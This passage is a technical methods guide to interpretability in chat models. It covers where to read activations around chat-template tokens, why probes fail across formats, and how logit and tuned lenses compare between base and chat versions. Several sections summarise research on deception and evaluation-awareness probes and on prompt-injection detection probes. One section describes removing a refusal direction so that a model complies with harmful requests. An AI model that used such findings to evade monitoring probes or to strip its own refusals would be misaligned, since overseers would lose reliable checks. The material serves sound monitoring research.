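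| Role-play samples, by character | 91–100% | 45–100% |
| Requested stories | 100% | 100% |
| Stories continued from a given opening | 20.5% | 100% |

Reading only the boundary would reveal the switch into a story when the user asks for one, but would usually miss the same state when the model continues an existing story. Averaging over the reply would have the opposite weakness.

The researchers repeated the study on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose closing tokens are an end-of-turn marker, a header-opening marker, "assistant", a header-closing marker and a line break. A feature at this boundary behaved similarly. It was inactive in every normal assistant sample and active in nearly all role-play and requested stories, and in 86% of continued stories. The pattern therefore isn't specific to Gemma's markers, although the tokens don't correspond one to one. The third token from the end is the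 turn-opening marker in Gemma and the role name in Llama.

### A summary or a collecting point

One explanation of these results is that the closing template tokens store a summary of the conversation that the model uses to generate its reply. Another is that they are attention sinks, tokens that receive a large share of attention whatever the text is about. An attention head's weights must add up to the same total at every position, so the head still has to put weight on some tokens when no earlier token is useful.

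Danilov and colleagues chose their positions partly because they regard attention sinks as places where models store information for later. But heavy attention alone is weak evidence of storage. For example, the start-of-input marker can attract heavy attention, but no token precedes it, so its activation at any layer is the same for every prompt and can't contain anything about the conversation. The same is true of the user's header if nothing before it varies. Only template tokens after the user's words can store a summary of them.

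The activations at those later tokens do depend on content, so the tokens are not pure sinks. Zhao and colleagues used the same template for every request to a given model, yet activations at its last token separated refused requests from answered ones. Minder and colleagues gave Gemma the same passage with two instructions, "Summarize the following text" and "Critique the following text". A feature for summary requests, which has half its activations on template tokens, reached 101 with the summary instruction and 17 with the critique instruction.

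Still, "summary of the conversation" is too strong a description of what the closing tokens hold. At the boundary, the model's activity for harmful requests it answered was similar to its activity for harmless ones, so the strongest signal there concerned the coming reply, not the request. Tone and subject features also grew at the same token, which fits this interpretation. The evidence best supports a mixed account in which the closing tokens gather what the model needs for its reply, while some of their activity is the same in every chat. Danilov and colleagues' filters removed features that were similar in all settings, so their results can't show how large this common part is.

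Several controls can separate these possibilities in a new experiment:

- **Same template, different content.** The analyst keeps every template token and changes the user's message, ideally without changing its length. If the activation at a template token hardly varies, it can't be storing a summary. If it varies, a probe should recover the property on messages unlike those in its training data, and the analyst should compare its accuracy with that of a probe at the last token of the user's text. Equal accuracy gives no reason to think that the template token adds anything.
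- **Same content, different wording.** This is Danilov and colleagues' check for features that respond to a fixed phrase in the prompt.
- **Same content, ordinary text instead of markers.** Written role names can replace the special tokens. If the information appears just as clearly at the last of these words, it belongs to the position before a reply and not to the markers.
- **Template activations from another conversation.** The analyst inserts them at the same tokens and observes the reply. If it takes up the other conversation's subject or decision, the model uses the content stored there. If it merely remains a normal assistant reply, the tokens may carry only the general signal.

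The last control would also settle what the insertion test on Gemma 2 left open.

### Choosing and reporting a position

A good rule for reading a property of the user's message is to use the earliest token that can attend to everything the property depends on. For a fact about a named person, this is the last token of the name, and for the harmfulness of a request, it is the last token of the request. For what the model is about to do, the natural choice is the generation boundary. A state that lasts through a reply is best read from several reply tokens or their average, with the template tokens left out or averaged separately.

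The analyst should choose the token position before looking at the test results, or choose it using separate prompts. Five closing tokens and 30 layers give 150 combinations, and the best of them will often look good by chance. Reporting results for neighbouring tokens also helps, because a finding that appears at only one position needs an explanation.

A report should identify the token by its function and its distance from the end of the prompt, and state the layer, template version and thinking setting. "The last token" is ambiguous because the thinking setting can change which token comes last. If activations are averaged over several tokens, the report should state where the span starts and ends and whether it includes template tokens. If there are no labelled examples for choosing a position, it is better to report every position examined than only the one with the most striking result.

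## Training probes and moving them between formats

A probe may separate true from false statements almost perfectly when a model reads them as plain text, but do no better than chance when a user puts the same statements to a chat model. The model may still represent truth in conversation, since the failure could have other causes. The analyst may have probed a token with a different function, the chat template may have shifted every activation, or the probe may have learned a feature of the original format instead of truth.

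### Why the same statements get different scores

If the analyst always reads the last token, wrapping "The city of Paris is in France." in a chat template moves the reading from the full stop to the generation boundary, where the activation mostly concerns the coming reply. Results from deception probes suggest that such a move can greatly reduce accuracy. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), a probe trained on prompt tokens with instructed deception and tested on response tokens with spontaneous deception was 50% accurate at layer 20 and 87% accurate at layer 35. The kind of deception changed along with the token position, but a probe trained on spontaneous deception and tested on instructed deception, using only response tokens, reached 87% at layer 20. The change of position is therefore the likelier cause of the first probe's failure at that layer.

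A shift is easier to repair. A linear probe answers "true" when its score $s(x) = w^\top x + b$ is positive. If the template adds the same vector $\delta$ to every activation, the score becomes

$$s(x+\delta) = s(x) + w^\top\delta.$$

The probe may then call every statement true, which gives 50% accuracy on a balanced test set, even though true statements still score higher than false ones. The AUROC measures this separation directly, as the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and adding a constant to all the scores does not change the AUROC.

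A probe can learn to detect format if its two classes differ in format. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, examined probes meant to distinguish tests from real requests. Researchers usually train these probes on benchmark questions and users' chat messages, which also differ in layout. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, such a probe classed 98.8% of the benchmark questions and none of the chat messages as tests. Devbunova then had another model rewrite the chat messages as multiple-choice questions and structured word problems, and the probe classed 94.5% of these as tests. Rewriting the chat messages in a formal tone without changing their layout had almost no effect.

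Training on all four combinations of purpose and layout reduced the error from 94.5% to 7.2%. This is a good fix for a known confound, but the test prompts came from the same four sources as the training prompts. The new probe may have learned to recognise those sources, including the style of the model that rewrote prompts.

### The cross-format grid

To find out why a probe fails, the analyst trains and tests it in both formats and on both checkpoints:

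1. Write each statement as plain text and in the native template. Split the statements, not the prompts, into training and test sets, so that no test statement appears in training in another format.
2. Record activations for the base model on plain text, the chat model on plain text and the chat model in its template. The base model in the chat template is an optional fourth condition, with the problems described earlier.
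3. Train a probe in each condition, choosing the layer on training statements only.
4. Test every probe in every condition and record both accuracy and AUROC. Three conditions give a grid of nine cells.

Transferring a probe is most informative when only one thing changes, either the model (from base to chat, on plain text) or the format (from plain text to the template, within the chat model). The analyst should compare each transferred probe with one trained in the target condition, because no probe can transfer well if the property isn't readable there.

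The analyst tests for a constant shift between formats by re-centring, which means subtracting from each activation the average for its format, computed on the training statements. Both formats need the same share of true statements, or the difference between the averages will partly reflect truth rather than format. To test for an effect of position, the analyst trains and tests the probe at the same token in both formats, such as the statement's full stop, and treats the generation boundary as a separate condition.

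Running the probe on the template with an empty user message shows how far the template alone pushes the score towards one class. If the two classes have different instructions or system messages, the analyst should also train a probe on that text with the statements removed. Any accuracy above chance then comes from the instructions or system messages.

Repeatedly training a probe on shuffled labels shows how high its accuracy can get by chance, including from picking the best layer. But it can't show whether the probe relies on a format cue, because shuffling also breaks the link between the cue and the label. Detecting a format cue requires a baseline that doesn't use the model's activations. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) uses classifiers based on prompt length and special tokens, along with random directions.

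Such baselines can be very strong. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) studied probes that look for planted instructions in the text an AI agent reads. Baselines using only position in the conversation and text length reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 on the usual test. Standard probes also raised false alarms on a median of 80% of harmless prompts taken from the same point in the same task. Adding harmless training examples with matching position and formatting cut this to 17% in applications the probe had seen in training.

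### Three patterns in an invented example

The figures in this table are invented. They describe three truth probes on one chat model, all read at the last token unless otherwise noted.

| Training → test (invented results) | Probe A | Probe B | Probe C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain → plain | 95% | 95% | 99% |
| Template → template | 94% | 94% | 71% |
| Template → plain | 52% | 51% | 70% |
| Plain → template | 51% | 50% | 50% |
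| The same, as AUROC | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| The same, re-centred | 94% | 51% | 50% |
| Plain → template, both at the full stop | 52% | 93% | 50% |

All three probes fail when moved from plain text to the chat template. Probe A's high AUROC shows that it still ranks examples well, and re-centring restores its accuracy, so the template shifted the activations. Re-centring doesn't help Probe B, but reading the activations at the full stop in both formats does, so its problem was the token position. If matching the position had also failed, that could have meant the model represents truth along different directions in the two formats.

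Probe C scores highest on plain text but is the least trustworthy. The template-trained probe scores about 70% in both formats, which is probably how accurately a probe can read truth here. Probe C's extra 29 points on plain text must come from something that the template removes. One possible cause is a space before every false statement, since some templates strip spaces from the start and end of a message. A classifier given only the tokens would detect such a space.

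### Changing only the instruction or the conversation

A few ordinary words can also change the format. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on bare statements and on the same statements placed between "Is the following correct?" and "Answer:". They used instruction-tuned models without a chat template, mainly Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For simple facts about cities, the two probes' directions were almost orthogonal in early and middle layers. The AUROC of probes trained on bare statements also fell sharply at some layers when they were tested on the questions, which a constant shift can't explain.

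The controls suggest that much of the change comes from reading activations at a position where an answer is due, more than from the question itself. Removing "Answer" while keeping the question brought the direction back close to the one for bare statements. Replacing the question with a meaningless sentence while keeping "Answer:" still moved the direction, though less than a real question did. Replacing the final colon with a full stop made little difference.

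Unlike the meaningless sentence, the question improved transfer from two-step arithmetic to city facts. Probes trained on the arithmetic transferred only weakly when the statements had no added text, but reached a mean AUROC of 0.96 when the prompts asked about correctness.

Collecting more examples with the same wording won't make a probe direction less dependent on that wording. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, wrapped identical tasks in 36 pairs of framings, one presenting the task as a test and the other as ordinary use. The direction between the average activations for the two framings barely depended on the tasks. Two halves of the task set gave directions with a cosine of 0.9995, while different pairs of framings gave a cosine of only 0.37. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, the choice of model accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in the resulting scores,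 so comparing models this way requires many wordings. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) found that the system prompt explained 71% of the variance in the performance of deception probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

A probe can be unstable even when the chat template is fixed. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a factuality probe on Gemma 3 27B in its native format. They applied it to the activations at the "Yes" or "No" that began the reply to each question. When a user said it was "opposite day" and two reversed answers followed, the probe's scores reversed too.

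The researchers then included such prompts in the training data, which should have separated factuality from the answer the model was likely to give. The scores still reversed after a conversation in which the model's character claimed spiritual powers, but mainly for questions on that topic. The model's own answers changed in a similar way, with accuracy falling from 78% to 0% on the topic but only from 99% to 95% on general science questions. A probe intended for long conversations therefore needs test examples from late in a conversation, including some on the conversation's subject.

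### Truthfulness and refusal in base and chat models

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether directions from base models still work after post-training. For truthfulness, they subtracted the average activation of false statements from that of true ones and used the result as a probe. They trained on five datasets and tested on a sixth. The main text describes prompts with four labelled examples, while the appendix describes statements without examples. In both versions, the base and chat models received the same text, and the researchers read the activations at its last token.

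| Test set | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, own probe | Base probe | Mistral-7B-Instruct, own probe | Base probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 94.7% | 95.9% | 95.9% | 95.8% |
| Spanish translations | 95.2% | 98.9% | 84.1% | 88.8% |
| Inventors | 88.7% | 92.2% | 87.9% | 90.2% |
| Animal classes | 98.8% | 96.5% | 99.1% | 98.9% |
| Chemical symbols | 96.2% | 95.1% | 79.9% | 84.2% |
| Scientific facts | 82.5% | 80.9% | 76.1% | 76.3% |

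The base model's probe was never more than 2.3 percentage points worse than the chat model's own, and it was better in seven of the twelve comparisons. Steering the chat models by adding the base model's direction also switched their answers between "TRUE" and "FALSE" about as effectively as adding their own direction.

The result for refusal was different. Du and colleagues subtracted the average activation on 128 harmless instructions from the average on 128 harmful ones. They removed this direction from the chat model to reduce refusals of harmful requests, or added it to cause refusals of harmless ones. The table gives the share of requests refused.

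| Chat model | Harmful: unchanged | Own direction removed | Base direction removed | Harmless: unchanged | Own direction added | Base direction added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98% | 1% | 95% | 0% | 100% | 8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98% | 0% | 87% | 2% | 75% | 9% |
| Qwen-1.5-0.5B | 85% | 4% | 13% | 3% | 68% | 27% |

Du and colleagues conclude that post-training preserves the truthfulness direction and changes the refusal direction. But in the refusal experiment, the prompt format also differed between the base and chat models. The chat models received their official templates, while the researchers wrote new ones for the base models. For Llama, they used "User:" and "Assistant:" in the base model's prompt and read the fourth token from the end, but read the last token of the chat model's prompt. For Qwen, where removing the base direction worked best, the base template used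 almost the same markers as the chat template, and the layer and token position were the same.

Format could therefore explain part of the contrast, but probably not all of it. Gemma's direction transferred poorly even though its base template was also fairly close to the official one. A direction from a Llama model with only supervised fine-tuning also transferred well to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, although the researchers read it from one token earlier. Removing this direction cut refusals of harmful requests to 36%, and adding it raised refusals of harmless ones to 98%.

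Another possible explanation is that the Llama base model's direction mostly represents harmfulness rather than refusal, since the model refused only 21% of harmful requests. Zhao and colleagues found that chat models represent the two separately. The comparison lacks a control that gives both checkpoints the same written role names and reads activations at the same token.

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, held the format fixed for probes that detect harmful requests by giving base and chat models the same raw text. Tsatsos averaged the activations of the last eight tokens. The 450 training prompts include harmless ones with alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?"

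In four model families, the base probe's AUROC changed by −0.006 to +0.027 when the probe was applied to the chat model. For Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from 0.908 to 0.925. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts rotated by 17 to 34 degrees, but a probe's scores change only when activations move along its weight vector, so a rotation can leave them largely intact.

This makes a format effect in the refusal experiment more plausible, since a related direction survived post-training in the same Llama model. The evidence isn't conclusive, because detecting harmful requests is not the same as controlling refusal. Tsatsos also didn't test whether the probes work inside a chat template. The probes' thresholds didn't carry over even to another set of raw prompts, where a threshold that had caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in the original set caught only 19% to 34%.

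Post-training also changes parts of a model's representation of truth. According to *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes transfer between ordinary falsehoods and sycophantic lies much better in base models than in chat models.

### Information that is readable before it has an effect

The generation boundary can also carry information that nobody has stated. In *Encoded Early, Used Late*, Okamoto and Sarti (2026) probed it for a conversation partner's expertise. They had Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct play both sides of 28 research-planning dialogues, each 12 turns long. Each character had one of four levels of expertise, from high-school student to professor, and was told not to mention credentials. They rebuilt each dialogue from both points of view, with the speaker as the assistant and the partner as the user. They then trained probes at the boundary before the speaker's next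 turn, on every fourth of the model's 80 layers.

Accuracy on the partner's level peaked at 79% at layer 8 and fell to near chance (25%) by layer 40. Accuracy on the speaker's own level, which the system prompt described, stayed above 60% at every layer. A classifier based on five features of writing style, such as sentence length and hedging, reached only 32%.

To test whether this information affected later layers, Okamoto and Sarti used 48 pairs of dialogues that differed in the partner's expertise. They added the difference between the two dialogues' activations at one layer and measured how far this moved the output of a last-layer probe towards its output for the other dialogue, where 1 means all the way. The effect was 0.01 at layer 8, 0.86 at layer 36 and above 0.90 from layer 40. The intervention therefore works poorly at the layer where a probe detects expertise best.

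The title's claim that the model uses the information late is less well supported. The experiment measured the effect by another probe's score, for a property that probes could barely recover in the later layers. A late change also has fewer layers in which to fade, while a change at layer 8, if it affects only the boundary, leaves the partner's words at earlier positions, where later layers can still use them. Late patches replaced about a third of the five most probable next tokens, but the probabilities hardly changed, with divergences of around $10^{-8}$.

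The 79% accuracy should also be treated with caution because it is the best result over 20 layers and several turns, from 56 speakers. Speakers' and partners' levels were paired unevenly, so guessing the partner's level from the speaker's own would be right 43% of the time, which is a stricter baseline than 25%. Checking whether the model's replies become simpler or more technical after each patch would test more directly whether the model uses the information the probe can read.

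## Reading the logit lens layer by layer

A probe has its own weights at each layer, so its accuracies at layers 10 and 20 come from two different classifiers. The logit lens applies the same output step at every layer, so an analyst can follow one prediction through the model and see at what depth it settles. When an analyst compares a base model with its chat version, differences in the weights, the template and the instruction can all affect how the prediction changes across layers. The two models may also be predicting different kinds of word, and some kinds settle earlier than others.

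### The convergence gap

Zhou (2026), in *The Convergence Gap*, compares each layer with the same model's own final prediction. If $p_\ell$ is the distribution that a lens gives at layer $\ell$ and $p_L$ is the model's final distribution, the convergence gap is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_\ell \,\|\, p_L) = \sum_w p_\ell(w)\,\ln\frac{p_\ell(w)}{p_L(w)}.$$

The sum runs over the vocabulary, and the natural logarithm gives the result in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). The gap is zero when the layer already gives the final prediction, and large when the layer assigns high probability to words that are very unlikely at the final layer.

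Suppose a vocabulary contains only "blue", "grey" and "red", and a base model and its chat version complete "The sky is" with identical final probabilities. The numbers in this table are invented.

| | blue | grey | red | Convergence gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, layer 20 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.045 |
| Chat model, layer 20 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.416 |
| Both models, final layer | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

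For the chat model, the sum is $0.4\ln\tfrac{0.4}{0.8} + 0.4\ln\tfrac{0.4}{0.1} + 0.2\ln\tfrac{0.2}{0.1} = 0.6\ln 2 \approx 0.416$. At layer 20, the chat model is 0.371 nats further from its final prediction than the base model is, although comparing their outputs would show no difference.

The gap also depends on how confident the final prediction is. If the base model's final probabilities were 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 instead, its gap at layer 20 would rise from 0.045 to 0.594, even with the same prediction at layer 20. Post-training often makes final predictions sharper, so a chat model could show a larger gap for this reason alone. A fair comparison has to match the two models' final predictions.

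### The tuned lens and its training text

To make up for the later updates that the logit lens leaves out, the tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues corrects each layer's activation before decoding it:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_\ell h + b_\ell)\big).$$

The vector $b_\ell$ stands in for the average of the missing updates. The matrix $A_\ell$ is needed because a model may represent the same content along different directions at different depths. Training adjusts both to minimise the KL divergence from the model's final distribution to the lens's distribution, the reverse of the order in the convergence gap. The target is the model's own prediction rather than the correct next word, so training doesn't reward the lens for learning facts that are absent from the model.

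Belrose and colleagues trained their lenses mostly on held-out pretraining text, cut into chunks of 2,048 tokens, so $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ fit the average token of that text. Ordinary documents contain few or no turn markers, and a line break in them rarely means that an assistant is about to reply. The lens may therefore be least accurate at the template tokens. It may also fit a base model on plain text better than a chat model in its template. The chat model would then seem to settle on its prediction at a later layer only because the lens fits it less well.

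The evidence on transfer is encouraging but doesn't settle this point. Belrose and colleagues applied a lens trained on LLaMA 13B to Vicuna 13B, a chat model made from LLaMA, and compared it with a lens trained on Vicuna itself. On web-style text, the borrowed lens was at most 0.3 bits per byte further from Vicuna's final output than the Vicuna-trained lens was. On a set of conversations, the two lenses didn't differ significantly. However, both lenses were trained on the same ordinary text, so the test doesn't show how the kind of training text affects a lens.

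*Silent Dissent* (2026) refitted a Jacobian lens on the instruction-tuned Gemma because the published lens came from the base model, but it still used Wikipedia text for the fitting. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) instead trained tuned lenses on a separate set of prompts from the task it was studying. In a check with a single random seed, the results were close to those of the plain logit lens. Training on task prompts can also produce misleading readings. If every training prompt ends in "yes" or "no", the learned bias $b_\ell$ alone can push those words to the top at a layer that has not yet processed the question.

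An analyst who uses a tuned lens on chat input should therefore measure its error on held-out chats, separately for template tokens and ordinary words, and do the same for the base model. Plotting the logit lens beside it also helps, because the logit lens is not trained on text that could favour one format.

### Later settling in six pairs of models

Zhou compared the base and chat versions of six models: DeepSeek-V2-Lite, Mistral 7B, OLMo 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and the 4B sizes of Gemma 3 and Qwen 3. Zhou gave the base models plain text and the chat models text in their native templates. In all six pairs, the tuned lens predictions were further from the model's final prediction in the chat version than in the base version through much of the later part of the network.

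These first curves mix the effects of weights, format and tokens, which all differ between the models. For Mistral, the curves average over about 1.38 million token steps from the base model and 0.50 million from the chat model, so the two models can't have been scored on exactly the same text.

Token steps were then matched on the final prediction's top probability, its entropy (how widely it spreads over the vocabulary) and the margin between its two most likely tokens. At least 79.6% of the steps could be matched. The chat models' late gap was still larger, by 0.425 nats with the logit lens and by 0.762 with the tuned lens. Sharper final predictions therefore don't explain the whole effect, and neither does the training of the tuned lens. But the effect is nearly twice as large with the tuned lens, so a figure in nats is hard to interpret without knowing which lens was used.

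Two further checks don't use the final distribution, and in both, the two models read identical token histories. The first adds up how much the decoded prediction still changes between neighbouring layers, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL. This total was 0.052 higher for the chat models. The second counts how often the top-ranked word still changes, and the chat models had 0.203 more changes per token. Both checks still depend on a lens to decode the layers, and both keep the chat models in their templates.

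Zhou exchanged MLPs between the two versions to find the layers responsible. An MLP is the part of a layer that processes each position separately, after attention has moved information between positions. Each exchange covered about 40% of the layers, such as layers 19 to 31 of Llama's 32 (numbered from 0). Zhou kept the preceding tokens fixed. The table gives the change in the convergence gap over the last fifth of the layers, averaged over five pairs. It excludes DeepSeek because DeepSeek routes each token through different MLPs.

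| Exchange | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model's MLPs placed in the base model | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.34 |
| Base model's MLPs placed in the chat model | −0.10 | −0.23 | −0.51 |

Any disturbance close to the output might delay settling. Zhou tested this on 120 prompts per model family by making random changes to the late layers, matched to the real change. The random changes moved the gap by 0.003 nats, compared with 0.327 for the real MLPs.

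A larger rerun with 600 prompts supports only half of the result. Placing the base model's late MLPs in the chat model still reduced the chat model's gap, by 0.625 nats. Placing the chat model's late MLPs in the base model increased the base model's gap by only 0.070 nats, with an interval that included zero. Exchanging a window just before the late one also reduced the chat model's gap, by 0.384 nats. The late MLPs contribute to the delay in the chat model but don't reliably create it in a base model, possibly because they depend on input from the chat model's earlier layers. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (Zhou, 2026) measured this dependence directly.

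The exchange also changed what the model wrote. When Gemma's chat model ran with the base model's late MLPs, a blind judge preferred the unmodified version on 94.7% of 225 prompts that called for an assistant's manner. Accuracy fell slightly on 60 multiple-choice questions, from 52% to 48%, and rose from 85% to 93% on 40 reasoning problems. The samples are small, and Zhou chose Gemma because its effects were among the largest. Still, the result suggests that much of the late processing affects how the model replies rather than which answer it gives.

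### The same reply in three formats

Zhou's template test separates the weights from the format. It used four of the model pairs and proceeded as follows:

1. The chat model, in its native template, wrote one reply to each prompt.
2. Zhou stored the token ids of that reply and forced the same ids through three conditions: the base model on plain text, the chat model on plain text and the chat model in its template.
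3. At each step of the reply, Zhou measured the late convergence gap with the plain logit lens and compared the conditions on the same prompt and step.

Forcing the tokens gives all three conditions the same reply, so only the weights or the text before the reply can differ. This removes a serious confound, because freely generated replies would differ in length and style across conditions, and the curves would partly reflect those differences.

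The chat model in its template exceeded the base model by 1.181 nats. Without the template, it exceeded the base model by 0.549. If $G$ stands for the late gap, the total splits into two steps:

$$\underbrace{G_{\text{chat, template}} - G_{\text{base, plain}}}_{1.181} = \underbrace{G_{\text{chat, plain}} - G_{\text{base, plain}}}_{0.549} + \underbrace{G_{\text{chat, template}} - G_{\text{chat, plain}}}_{0.632}$$

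The 0.549 is due to the weights, because the two models read identical input. The 0.632 is due to the format, because the weights and the reply stay fixed while the template is added or removed. This figure includes the effect of any default system message. An analyst who compared only the base model on plain text with the chat model in its template would have attributed to post-training more than twice the effect it has on plain text.

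But we can't conclude from this test that format causes 54% of the delay in general, because the test didn't include the base model with the template. The 0.632 is the template's effect on weights that learned to use it. The same tokens might have no effect on a base model, or might delay it too. The 1.181 could therefore divide quite differently if the template were added before the weights were changed. Measuring that split would require the missing condition, which would be hard to interpret for the reasons given earlier.

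The replayed text also favours the chat-template condition. The chat model wrote the reply in its template, so its final predictions there are probably more confident than in the other two conditions, and more confident final predictions enlarge the gap. Zhou therefore repeated the comparison with matched final predictions, then reran the whole test on continuations that the base model had written from plain text.

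| Replayed text and comparison | Chat in template minus base | Chat on plain text minus base | Chat in template minus chat on plain text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model's reply, same steps | +1.181 | +0.549 | +0.632 |
| Chat model's reply, matched endpoints | +0.548 | +0.202 | +0.357 |
| Base model's text, same steps | +0.610 | +0.429 | +0.181* |
| Base model's text, matched endpoints | +0.025* | +0.012* | −0.106* |

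An asterisk marks a value whose interval includes zero. Matching the endpoints reduced the weights' share of the effect from 0.549 to 0.202 and the format's share from 0.632 to 0.357. Both shares remain clearly above zero, so the weights and the template each delay settling on the chat model's own replies. The matched figures no longer add up exactly because each comparison keeps slightly different steps.

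The evidence is much weaker on the base model's text. In the direct comparison, the effect of the weights is still distinguishable from zero, but the interval for the template's effect runs from −0.105 to +0.467. With matched endpoints, neither effect is distinguishable from zero. Zhou cautions that this last matching was poorer than planned and uses the reverse replay only to support the direction of the effect. Even that overstates the evidence, since the last row gives a negative estimate for the template. The finding that chat models settle later is therefore well supported for text written in the style of a chat model, but uncertain for other text.

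Zhou places three other limits on the claim. Plain text is an unusual input for a chat model, so the smaller gap measured there shouldn't replace the one measured in the native template. Swapping MLPs creates hybrid models that nobody uses. And the study doesn't show that a larger gap predicts better instruction following or any other behaviour.

The test is easy to repeat with any lens because it needs only stored token ids and three forward passes. The template shifts every later token, so the analyst should align the conditions by position in the reply. The analyst should also treat the first reply token separately, because the model predicts it at the last word of the prompt in plain text but at the generation boundary in the template. From the second reply token onwards, the model reads the same token in all three conditions.

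### What one added instruction does

The replay holds the request constant, but many comparisons between base and chat models change it. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) shows how far an instruction can move the curves when the weights and the template stay fixed. Rana gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 prompts with one natural single-word answer, such as "The largest planet in our solar system is ____". In the baseline, the prompt told the model to answer with one word. In the other condition, it also named the expected word and told the model not to use it.

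The model often used the forbidden word anyway. Over 16 sampled answers per prompt, it did so 5.4% of the time when the word's baseline probability was below 0.2, and 43.9% of the time when that probability was at least 0.8. Rana divided the 903 prompts in the second group by whether the model's most probable answer obeyed the instruction.

| Prompts with a baseline probability of at least 0.8 | Probability of the word without the instruction | With the instruction |
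|---|---|---|
| Model obeys (465 prompts) | 0.93 | 0.22 |
| Model disobeys (438 prompts) | 0.94 | 0.86 |

The two groups start from almost the same probability, so the difference isn't due to how strongly the question suggests the word. Part of the difference does follow from how failure is defined, because a prompt counts as a failure only if the forbidden word stays probable. With the logit lens, the word appears only in the late layers, and the curves for obeyed and disobeyed instructions separate in layers 22 to 27, the last six of the model's 28.

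Earlier layers may have used the instruction even when the lens curve stays flat until layer 22. Rana replaced the residual stream at the position before the answer, one layer at a time, with the one from the baseline run. Up to layer 17, this changed the word's probability by less than 0.01, because later layers could still attend to the instruction's tokens. At layer 27, it raised the probability by 0.38 on prompts where the model had obeyed, so by then that one position holds much of the instruction's effect. On prompts where the model had disobeyed, the replacement lowered the probability in most late layers, by up to 0.15. Naming a word can make it more likely, and the instruction did so in 27% of the failures and 13% of the successes.

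The instruction therefore both mentions the word and forbids it. A prompt that mentions the word without forbidding it would separate the two effects. The same control is worth adding whenever an instruction contains the word being scored with the lens.

These late layers overlap with the depth at which Zhou found the largest differences between base and chat models. If the chat prompt carries a request that the base prompt lacks, a late difference between the two models' curves may come from the request alone. Rana tested one model on one-word answers, so the difference may appear at other depths with other models or instructions.

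Rana's first version reported quite different numbers and contained errors that are easy to make. Rana ran the chat model without its template, applied the final normalisation twice at the last layer, and patched activations into a stored state that earlier patches had already altered. Rana also attributed 87.5% of the failures to naming the word, based partly on attention patterns. The corrected version found the same attention pattern in 89.6% of failures and 92.6% of successes, so it can't explain the failures. Because many corrections were made at once, it is unclear how much of the difference came from the missing template. Two of Rana's later checks would suit any lens study. They test whether the lens at the last layer reproduces the model's actual output and whether patching an activation with itself changes nothing.

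### Which word the lens is scoring

In the French example, the next word at the generation boundary is "The", so a lens that scores "The" measures the layer at which the model's prediction of the opening word settles. A curve that settles later at this boundary usually doesn't show that the chat model reaches the answer later.

Kim and No (2026), in *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, found that the choice of first word can have little effect on whether the answer is correct. They ranked the possible first words of a reply to school arithmetic problems, such as "First", "Let" and "To", then forced the model to begin with one of them and let it finish normally. The chat version of Gemma 4 31B gave the top-ranked word an average probability of 0.995 and the twentieth about 0.0000003, yet it solved 96.66% of the problems when it began with the top-ranked word and 96.63%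 when it began with the twentieth. The base version spread its probability more widely, and its accuracy fell from 70% to 55% between the same two ranks.

For this chat model, the opener's probability contains almost no information about whether the answer will be right. In the other chat models that Kim and No tested, accuracy fell by 2 to 6 percentage points over the same ranks. The layer at which an opener settles can't be used to tell where the answer settles. Comparing that layer with a base model's curve is even worse, because a base model's first word is more closely tied to whether its answer is right.

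The answer may be present before the reply begins, at another position or in a form that the lens doesn't rank first. *MicroLens* (2026) gives an example in which Gemma 3 4B's chat version had to name a capital after thinking step by step. The logit lens ranked "Canberra" first at the question mark from layer 27 of 34, before the model had written any reasoning. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained small neural-network probes on the activations that produce the first reply token. In four chat models and their base versions, the probes predicted better than chance which option the model would choose after explaining itself. Such a probe may detect which option looks attractive rather than a finished decision, but in both cases the information is present before the first reply token.

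The opposite mistake is to treat a prediction that settles early as evidence of early knowledge. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, applied tuned lenses to four base models. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top predictions were among the ten most frequent tokens, compared with about a third of the final predictions. Most of these early predictions later changed. Articles, prepositions and punctuation reached the top ranks earlier than nouns and verbs. In multi-token names such as "New York City", the first token settled later than the rest. If a base model is scored on "Paris" and a chat model on "The", the predictions could therefore settle at different depths simply because one word is a noun and the other an article. Zhou's averages over whole replies include both kinds of word, so they don't isolate the answer either.

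Settling on an answer in a late layer isn't a reliable sign that the model is uncertain or wrong. Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025), in *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, measured prediction depth, the layer after which the top-ranked answer no longer changes, on multiple-choice questions. They tested Llama-3-8B, its chat version and three other chat models, scoring only the answer letters. Right and wrong answers settled at similar layers. Wrong ones tended to settle slightly later, but the correlation was below 0.3 in 80% of model-dataset combinations.

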